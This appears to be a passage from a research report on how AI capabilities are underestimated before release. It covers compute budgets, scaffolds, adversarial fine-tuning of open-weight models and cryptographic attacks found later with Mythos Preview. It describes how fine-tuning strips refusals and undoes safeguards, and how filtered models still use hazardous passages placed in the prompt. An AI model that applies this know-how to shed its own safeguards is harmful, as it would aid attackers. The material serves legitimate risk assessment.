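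They then estimated how reach and reliability changed with a model's release date, adjusting for task difficulty. On the capture-the-flag exercises, a task of average difficulty was about 49 percentage points more likely to be within reach of the newest model than of the oldest, and the improvement was greatest on the harder exercises. On SWE-Bench Pro the equivalent difference was only 3.5 points. Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and reliability improved on all but HealthBench. They treated The Last Ones separately because it has only one task.

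Efficiency improved less consistently. On the capture-the-flag exercises, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest for the tasks it could solve, but there was no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

So newer models benefit from large budgets more because they can solve more of the difficult tasks, and solve them more consistently, than because they work faster. Extra tokens help a model that can notice a failed approach and try something else, but not one that keeps repeating it. McFadyen and colleagues give roughly this explanation, but they did not test it directly.

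The pattern has exceptions. After a model's first successes, additional tokens raised scores much faster for newer models than for older ones on the capture-the-flag exercises, and somewhat faster on FrontierMath and TerminalBench. On the other three main benchmarks, newer and older models improved at similar rates. On The Last Ones, scores levelled off for both the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing a large share of the attack and had fewer steps left to gain.

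This is a problem for relative assessments, because the new model may look similar to the older one at a small budget even though it would perform much better at a larger one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over the same wide range of budgets.

### Feedback and choosing the right answer

In real use, a model often can't find out whether its answer is correct. In the experiment, such feedback made a large difference on some tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing more submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three main benchmarks, feedback made no statistically clear difference to whether a model eventually succeeded.

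Feedback also accounts for part of the gain from larger budgets on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, an average of about 12.

The feedback is more realistic for some tasks than for others. An attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked, and a programmer can run the code. For these tasks, the feedback condition is probably the better guide to what a determined user could achieve. Someone who wants advice on an open-ended scientific question usually has no such check, so the no-feedback condition is more appropriate.

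Even that condition is generous, because a model receives credit if any of its submissions was correct, whereas a real user would have to know which one to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, the success rate fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. It did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct repair kept it. A small pilot suggested that another model could choose among the answers well enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

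The same issue affects attempts made in parallel. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. The average success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where any score above a fixed cut-off counted as a success. For a medical question, though, the extra successes are only useful to someone who can recognise the best of the ten answers. On the three benchmarks that involve tools, the success rate rose by three to six percentage points. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

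### Changing the scaffold

McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout the main experiment and describe their results as a conservative lower limit on what more computation can achieve. Other researchers have varied the scaffold instead. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a pre-registered comparison of scaffolds, with hypotheses and methods made public before data collection began. The GAIA benchmark tests general assistants on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning.

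Five models attempted 139 GAIA questions three times in each of three scaffolds. The questions came from the two easier of the benchmark's three levels. The baseline scaffold was a simple loop of reasoning and acting. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor that carried out the plan, and a rater that decided whether the answer was good enough. The third had a planner and an executor but no rater.

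The largest difference was on the second level, where Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the questions correctly with the baseline and 84% with the three-role scaffold. This difference of 28 percentage points excludes attempts that ended because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. If those attempts count as failures, the difference is 14 points.

There is a more serious problem with the comparison. The baseline came with a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with the baseline therefore measures the tools as well as the structure of the scaffold. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and between them Opus 4.7 differed by only about one point. The choice still mattered for some models:

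| Model, second level of GAIA | With a rater | Without a rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 25% | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 71% | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84% | 82% | 1 point |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 75% | 86% | 11 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 82% | 4 points |

(The differences come from unrounded scores and ignore which scaffold did better.)

No scaffold was best for every model. The rater seems to have helped Haiku 4.5 greatly, while Gemini did better without it. Of all the combinations on this level, Gemini with the planner and executor had the lowest cost per correct answer, at $0.23, and the highest accuracy when attempts lost to the software fault count as failures. But Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode to control costs, and a separate planner may help less with a model that already reasons at length before it acts.

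### Scaffold effects and ordinary chance

A difference between two scaffolds means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same scaffold. Most earlier comparisons ran each combination of model and scaffold only once. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* ("harness" is another word for scaffold), Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. They then repeated runs with nothing changed to measure that variation.

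Liu and Han mostly found no detectable effect from changing the scaffold. On 45 difficult software repairs, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning them with the scaffold unchanged. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 36 or 37 of these repairs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of about 445 repairs, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons.

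There were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode on the larger set, apparently because OpenCode did not let it continue answers that had reached the length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the difficult tasks.

This is good evidence against many of the smaller gains that scaffold makers advertise, because repeated runs of the same setup can differ by as much as six points. It is weaker evidence that scaffolds never matter for the best models. With 45 tasks, the experiment would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. On the larger set, Opus 5.5 already completed more than 93% of tasks in every scaffold, so even an excellent new scaffold could hardly have raised its score.

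Liu and Han also cut off internet access after finding that 71% of early DeepSeek and Qwen attempts had fetched the published repair. This made the comparison fairer but removed any advantage a scaffold might gain from better searching.

Differences can be much larger when a scaffold is badly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 result was similar, since the official software had been discarding the model's reasoning. Both large gains came from removing an obstacle. This may be why the experiments seem to disagree. Scores can differ greatly between scaffolds when one of them lacks something the model needs, but very little when all of them work well.

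This is fairly encouraging for pre-deployment assessment, because a careful tester can look for lost memory, truncated answers and missing tools, and can run a second scaffold to check whether the first is limiting the model's performance.

### Do stronger models depend less on their scaffolds?

If models depend less on scaffolds as they improve, the gains discovered after release should shrink. Published results on SWE-bench, an older benchmark of software repairs, seem to support this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, gives scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the scores range from 73.2% to 77.6%. But these figures come from different sources, and the narrower range covers fewer scaffolds and two versions of the model.

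Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but rejected the prediction because Opus 4.7 gained the most over the baseline on the harder questions. That conclusion relies on a comparison with a baseline that had different tools. Between the two scaffolds with matching tools, the difference shrinks as the three Anthropic models become more capable, from 26 points for the weakest to one point for the strongest. Gemini's 11-point difference does not fit this pattern, so the evidence is mixed rather than against the prediction.

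Which models benefit from a more elaborate scaffold may depend on the task. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with the more elaborate OpenCode on ten open-weight models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. On software repairs, OpenCode mainly helped the weaker models. On open-ended work, such as writing a whole program from scratch, the stronger models benefited, because the weaker ones could not make good use of the added complexity.

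Hu and colleagues then added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Structured file-handling tools and task-specific assistant agents gave some of the most stable improvements. General-purpose assistants and compressing old history sometimes made results worse. The full set of components raised Qwen3.7-Max's score on the program-writing benchmark by 7.4 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 6.2. The models ran with reasoning mode off and with fewer steps than the benchmark normally allows, so the gains might differ with reasoning on or a higher step limit.

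*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about how a model's size affects its dependence on the scaffold. It cites a comparison by Zhao and colleagues in which one lightweight coding model's success rate differed by up to 44 points across six scaffolds. A developer could reasonably expect scaffolds to add little to a strong model on routine tasks with a clear procedure, but that assumption would be unsafe for the long, open-ended tasks that many of the most serious threat models involve.

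Nearly all these experiments compare scaffolds that existed at about the same time. They help to estimate how far the tested score *L* falls short of *U(0)*, the best score available on release day, but are much less useful for estimating how quickly the best available score, *U(t)*, rises afterwards. However, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, cited by Liu and Han, compared 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold while keeping the model fixed. They found no significant improvement in the score, although token use nearly doubled. Routine updates to a mature scaffold may therefore use up little of a safety margin. A new technique could still use up much more of it at once, and 35 updates to one product are not enough to show how often that happens.

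## Experiments on fine-tuning released models

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so a developer who releases them has to estimate what the model could do after others have trained it. A few developers have tested this before release by training the model as an attacker might. Other researchers have tried to build models that gain little from such training.

### Adding a skill or uncovering one

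Suppose a model scores 10% on a biology test before fine-tuning and 60% after. It may have learned the biology from the new data, or it may have already known the answers but refused to give them or failed to put them in the form the test required. The scores alone can't distinguish these cases. The difference matters because testers could have found existing knowledge with better elicitation, whereas adding new knowledge depends on data that an attacker may not have.

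*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports an extreme change in score after fine-tuning. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After further training, it scored above the human expert baseline. OpenAI also tested a version that it had trained only to stop refusing, which let it partly separate the causes. It attributes most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing, leaving a smaller share for the specialist training data.

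The amount of training a model needs before it shows a skill is another clue to whether the skill was hidden or missing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" around them. If so, a hidden skill returns after very little training, while a missing one should take longer to learn.

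O'Brien and colleagues also ran an experiment that distinguishes the two more clearly. They trained some models on text with hazardous biology removed. They trained another on the full text, then trained it further to suppress its knowledge of that biology. When they fine-tuned both kinds on text unrelated to biology, the suppressed knowledge quickly returned, although the new text could hardly have been its source. The models trained without the hazardous material did not improve.

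### OpenAI's attempt to find the worst case

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Such an attacker could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of additional training. OpenAI simulated this attacker by fine-tuning gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity with its own most effective reinforcement learning methods. It left out AI self-improvement, the third danger it tracks, because it judged gpt-oss far from the relevant threshold and thought fine-tuning unlikely to change that.

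OpenAI wanted to know whether gpt-oss went beyond what people could already get elsewhere. For biology, it compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of its own o3 that did not refuse requests. For cybersecurity, it compared the fine-tuned model only with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" capability level in both fields.

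In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that.

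OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 cybersecurity capture-the-flag exercises, but its score on a separate professional-level set rose so slightly that chance could account for the change. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training could not raise its scores by removing refusals, and browsing helped the fine-tuned model only about 4% of the time. OpenAI estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention.

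Most of the failures in cybersecurity came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. A better scaffold might correct some of these mistakes, and OpenAI acknowledges that its scaffolds were fairly simple. The cybersecurity result therefore depends heavily on the tools of August 2025.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and this finding contributed to its decision to release the weights. The comparison with rival open-weight models probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the rivals. Its estimate of how capable fine-tuning could make gpt-oss is less certain, because the fine-tuning data was limited and did not include the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training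 data. An attacker might get further by using more data or by training the model on those documents.

### Releases in 2026

Not all developers have adopted the practice. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before releasing weights. But Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model with 32 billion parameters, says the company skipped these tests, assuming that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Meta plans to explore such tests for later releases.

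That assumption seems weak for an open-weight model, because one expert can retrain it and share the result with everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Skipping the exercise also made Meta's results harder to interpret. Its model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 11 for gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss. In some attempts, models described the steps of an attack in general terms without carrying them out, which Meta thinks safety training may have caused. Meta's scores may therefore understate what both its new model and the baseline models could do.

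Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, tested a retrained version of Inkling, an open-weight model it released in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists a fine-tuning study "to elicit worst-case capabilities" alongside the company's internal tests and reviews by four outside organisations. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) adds that the company used versions with suppressed refusals to estimate hidden capability in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The card gives no scores for those versions, so it does not show how hard the testers tried or how much the models improved.

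The company delayed releasing the weights of its next model. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that users could fine-tune the model on the company's servers immediately, and that the weights would follow a week later, once outside testers had finished. A week is little time to learn from how people fine-tune the model.

Developers can also reuse an earlier worst-case estimate. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* covers models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content. OpenAI applied its earlier findings on gpt-oss to these models because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data. This is reasonable, because an attacker could start from the original gpt-oss anyway.

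### Limits built in during training

Testers cannot try every kind of fine-tuning, so it would help if a released model lacked the knowledge an attacker wants and could not easily acquire it. Safeguards that developers add after the main training run have mostly been too fragile to ensure this. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo them within several hundred steps (weight updates) of fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a paper on why such defences erode as training continues, points out that an attacker also needs the model to remain useful. A defence could therefore succeed by making the retrained model incoherent, even if the model no longer refuses harmful requests.

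O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge of hazardous biology out of their models from the start. They filtered out documents containing terms linked to the subject, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9% from the final phase. A more precise version used a second model to check the flagged documents, and even this took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

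The team measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. Anyone who always picks the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options together.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models' scores stayed low, and they resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. Their performance on unrelated subjects had not declined.

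The protection has a large gap, however, because the filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers put one in the prompt. A second safeguard, which disrupts the way a model processes hazardous text, reduced this problem, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a good search tool could find the passages without the model, which limits how much the model adds. An agent that finds, reads and applies them on its own might still save a novice a lot of work.

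They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. Good data may be harder to get. The biology test belongs to a set of tests and training texts that cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to build something similar. Nobody has established how much of this data an attack would need.

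It is also unclear how well filtering works in larger models. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a capable model may be able to work out what the filter removed through general reasoning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model did no worse on biology than o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing every flagged document, so this result does not necessarily conflict with *Deep Ignorance*.

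Casper and colleagues conclude from the evidence so far that filtering is more durable when it covers a whole field of science or engineering than when it targets a niche topic or a tendency such as producing toxic language. The question is still open for hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

### What a fine-tuning run costs

The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two GPUs, the processors used to train models. It used one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Both used a similar amount of computation per token, so the attack needed roughly 0.06% of the original computation. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues needed 80 GPUs for a day and a half to filter the training data.

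The proportion can be even smaller for a large model. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, Inkling was trained on 45 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many as the attack used. But hardware is a bigger obstacle with a model this large. The *Inkling Model Card* specifies at least eight high-end GPUs just to run the model at full precision, and training takes more memory. An attacker could use a hosted fine-tuning service instead, but the provider could then watch what they do.

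OpenAI's seven-figure budget is at the other end of the range. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many long attempts at each task, so dataset size is a poor guide to cost. Even so, such an attack is much cheaper than developing a comparable model.

### Gains that depend on the scaffold

A fine-tuned model may need particular software around it, called a scaffold, to perform well. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran four fine-tuned coding models in four scaffolds on 500 real software problems. Two of the models, SWE-Lego and Nebius, had learned from records of agents working in the OpenHands scaffold. The table compares each with the same model before that training.

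| Scaffold | SWE-Lego: before | After | Change | Nebius: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 29.0% | 52.6% | +23.6 | 25.2% | 49.7% | +24.5 |
| Claude Code | 23.2% | 44.2% | +21.0 | 26.8% | 46.0% | +19.2 |
| OpenCode | 18.4% | 8.4% | −10.0 | 27.6% | 35.8% | +8.2 |
| mini-swe-agent | 8.0% | 37.6% | +29.6 | 14.0% | 20.4% | +6.4 |

SWE-Lego's score collapsed in OpenCode because the scaffold could not parse the model's tool-call format. Nebius did not have this problem, but it still lost most of its gain in OpenCode and mini-swe-agent.

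Thangarajah and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes a model depend on the conventions of the scaffold it was trained in, since scores vary more between scaffolds after fine-tuning than before. The changes in the table suggest this is only partly true. SWE-Lego gained more in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands because the original model had done so badly in mini-swe-agent. Across the four models and four scaffolds, only SWE-Lego in OpenCode did worse after fine-tuning.

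The researchers also fine-tuned a model on records of 576 problems solved in Claude Code. Without a separate planning step, its score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. They interpret the smaller gains as evidence that the model had learned a general planning skill. But 1.6 points is only eight problems out of 500, and Liu and Han found differences of up to six points between repeated runs of an unchanged setup.

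With the same weights, SWE-Lego solves very few problems in OpenCode but more than half in OpenHands. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model in only one scaffold could therefore badly underestimate it. Poor transfer between scaffolds also offers little protection against misuse, because attackers can choose the scaffold that suits their model.

### How long a worst-case estimate lasts

OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most of the attackers it has to worry about, so its failure to make gpt-oss much more dangerous is good evidence that most of them could not have done so in August 2025 either.

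The evidence supports the conclusions that gpt-oss added little to what open-weight models could already do, and that even a well-funded attacker could not raise it to the High level. The first conclusion becomes safer as other developers release better models, because gpt-oss then adds even less. The second becomes less secure, because later attackers can use better scaffolds, better training methods and examples from stronger models. OpenAI tried training gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, which did not help, but attackers now have much better models to copy.

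A developer releasing a new model could not simply reuse OpenAI's comparison models either. Amazon (2026) released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Ergo scored 65% on Amazon's private software engineering test, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had classified as High in cyber capability that April, scored 55%. Although a coding test does not measure hacking skill, o3 is probably no longer a useful comparison for new open-weight models.

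Updating the comparison creates another problem, which *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* anticipated. In 2025, gpt-oss was the new model under test, and by 2026 it was part of Meta's baseline. If each new release only has to stay close to the previous ones, a series of small steps could reach a dangerous level without any developer finding a large increase. For example, seven releases that each add three points would raise the best available score by 21. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that staying within the existing frontier is not enough, but it still based its conclusion about Inkling on a comparison with other open-weight models. To notice the total increase, developers would also have to compare each model with a fixed threshold.

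## Capabilities found in models already in use

Controlled experiments measure how much a chosen prompt, scaffold or dataset adds to a model's capabilities, but not how often or how soon people discover important capabilities after a release. The evidence on that comes from a handful of cases, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. The most useful cases include a dated assessment of a model and a dated later finding about the same model, but few published cases have both.

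The three discoveries in the table all concern Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected partners. Nobody has published their exact dates, so the last column gives the longest delay that fits the public dates.

| Later finding | Result reported in April | Finder | Known by | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematical weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme | Programming errors in cryptography libraries | Anthropic | June | 12 weeks |
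| A faster attack on a weakened form of the AES cipher | Programming errors in cryptography libraries | Anthropic | 28 July | 16 weeks |
| Completion of Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems | Failure by an earlier version of the model | AISI | 11 June | 9 weeks |

### Mythos Preview and cryptography

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or website is authentic. Its designers built it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use. It had reached the third round of a US government competition for new standards, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview improved on the best known attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

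HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could be used in an attack if it could be found efficiently, but they had not established whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be. Mythos Preview found one, and the resulting attack roughly halves the effective length of the key. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work falls from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times less. The larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive.

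Several copies of the model worked together in a scaffold with mathematical software and access to published papers. One copy rejected the central idea as infeasible. A second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The Anthropic researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on project management. A well-funded user with the same access could presumably have done this without specialist knowledge.

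Anthropic's other main result concerns the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's data. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study weaker versions with fewer. Mythos Preview found an attack on seven rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. In the earlier attack, one stage had to try 256 possible values and look each one up in a huge table. The model devised a way to compute the table entries that gives the same result for all 256. The attack is useless in practice, because the victim would first have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker.

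The AES result also almost didn't happen. In its first runs the model gave up, writing that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher, and a tester who stopped there would have recorded a failure. A researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and so need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its own scaffold to search for new ideas. After a few more such messages and several hundred million tokens, it found the central idea. The finished attack took a billion output tokens, at least ten times the largest budget in any of McFadyen and colleagues' experiments.

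### Had anyone looked before April?

Before the announcement, Anthropic's researchers had examined encryption software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found weaknesses in the world's most popular cryptography libraries. All of these came from programming mistakes, and the algorithms themselves were sound as far as anyone knew.

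Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety documentation published the same day, describes cyber tests using capture-the-flag exercises, known flaws in open-source software and the Firefox browser. Outside testers also tested the model on simulated networks and on escaping from a restricted computer. None of these tests covered original research on encryption algorithms, and the public record does not show whether anyone had asked the model to attempt such research before April.

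The existing tests could also reveal little more about the model's ability. Anthropic ran 35 hacking challenges from one public benchmark, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt. A perfect score shows that the model is at least as good as the test requires, but not how much better it is. Anthropic therefore put more weight on searches for unknown flaws in real software, which is how it learned of the programming errors.

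If Anthropic used the same version of the model throughout, the HAWK attack is probably a case of a missed capability. The scaffold resembled Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Carlini and colleagues had already used to look for software flaws, so the technique existed at release. The researchers added a new question, a large budget and, for AES, some persistence. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post by a cryptography researcher, supports this reading and describes the HAWK attack as a more thorough use of well-known tools, with no fundamentally new mathematics.

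Testers can't put every hard research question to a model before release at $100,000 each. But once one search succeeds, people know where to look next, so late discoveries of this kind may come in clusters. After the first two results, Anthropic broadened its search and found more, including Mythos Preview's attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The attack takes under an hour on a desktop computer, while the best previously published attack on the same rounds needed about 2⁸⁶ steps.

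### The response, and the December statement

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and waited until 28 July to publish it with its code. It shared advance copies with the US government and industry partners. It also worked with three universities on CryptanalysisBench, a set of tests that lets others measure the same ability in other models. These steps were aimed at cipher designers and future testing. Anthropic had already limited the model to selected partners, so it had little need to restrict access further.

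Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview because of its skill at attacking software. The restriction happened to cover an ability that the April tests had not revealed, so in effect it gave the company a wide safety margin. But Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, the same month it told HAWK's designers about the attack. Its July post reports the attack only for Mythos Preview, so it is unclear whether ordinary users could also have found it with Fable 5.

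Checking the attacks accounted for part of the delay before publication. The HAWK attack was easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key. The AES attack is far too large to run, so after the model took about a week to discover it, two researchers spent nearly a month gaining confidence that it was correct. Even so, the blog post describes it as a modest improvement on work from 2013 and expresses doubt that the whole speedup would survive a fully detailed analysis.

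More serious discoveries followed in the autumn. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect the new quantum-resistant standards, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets by the time of the announcement.

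Unlike the HAWK case, the December case is an example of testing before release that worked, because the companies made these discoveries "while testing unreleased models". Anthropic and OpenAI now describe tests of cryptographic ability as a way to learn what a model can do before they release it. The HAWK result may have encouraged that, though the statement does not mention HAWK.

The companies informed the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They are adding safeguards to the models they already sell, to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This last step suggests that a discovery in an unreleased model can be a reason to reassess released ones. Once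 people know a weakness exists, they have more reason to search for it, and a less capable model might be enough to find it. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because they are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

### Two versions of Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute (AISI) got better results from Mythos Preview simply because it also tested a later checkpoint, a copy of the model saved further into its development. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the earlier checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of its 32 steps on average. That checkpoint did not finish Cooling Tower, a simulation of a network that controls physical equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

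The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The institute concludes that a later version of the same model can meaningfully change an estimate of what AI can do, even without a new release.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the size of the improvement. Two identical models that each finished The Last Ones 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is more informative, because three successes show that the newer checkpoint could complete it.

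Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, identifies the stronger checkpoint as the one Anthropic gave to its partners on 7 April. The weaker one was an internal version from earlier in development. The model therefore improved before release, and partners already had a version that could finish Cooling Tower while the published evaluation recorded a failure.

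The system card discloses that the outside cyber testers had an early snapshot, that their scores were still rising at the token limit, and that the results are a lower limit. A reader could still easily have taken the failure as a limit of the released model. Unlike the HAWK case, this one could be remedied fairly easily by repeating the most important tests on the final version and naming the version beside each result. But repeating tests takes time, and outside testers often receive a model only shortly before its launch.

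### Scaffolds built by outsiders

Anthropic and AISI had early access to the model and large budgets. Most users have neither, but there are many more of them, and some have strong reasons to experiment. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code. Goemans and colleagues cite this as an example of better base models giving attackers more to gain from building elaborate systems.

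The case is good evidence that serious attackers build scaffolds, so a red team has to do the same to represent them. It is weaker evidence of a newly discovered capability. Showing one would require comparing the group's results with the model's results in tests before release, which Goemans and colleagues do not do. The scaffold may have drawn out a skill that testers had missed. It may also have let the group do familiar things faster and with fewer people, which would matter to the victims but would not contradict the original assessment.

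Some outsiders publish their scaffolds. Poetiq, a company that builds scaffolds around other developers' models, released results in 2025 that Goemans and colleagues cite as evidence that a developer may not find the best scaffold before deployment. Poetiq has an obvious incentive to publicise its best results, but its claims are easier to check than an attacker's when the scaffold and the benchmark are public.

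Goemans and colleagues also describe an earlier example of a developer's own work. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 it became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Several outside groups have since built systems for the same purpose, some with few resources.

### A new model or a new use of an old one?

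A new model may not be the only cause of the striking results that arrive with it. In April 2026, Anthropic had a stronger model and also launched Project Glasswing, which gave partners up to $100 million in credits to search their own software for flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

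A sharp rise in spending could have produced much of the increase in those figures, so they don't prove a leap in the ability to find flaws. According to AISLE, a security company, even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. This is only partial evidence against a leap, because recognising a flaw in a piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, had already searched it with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

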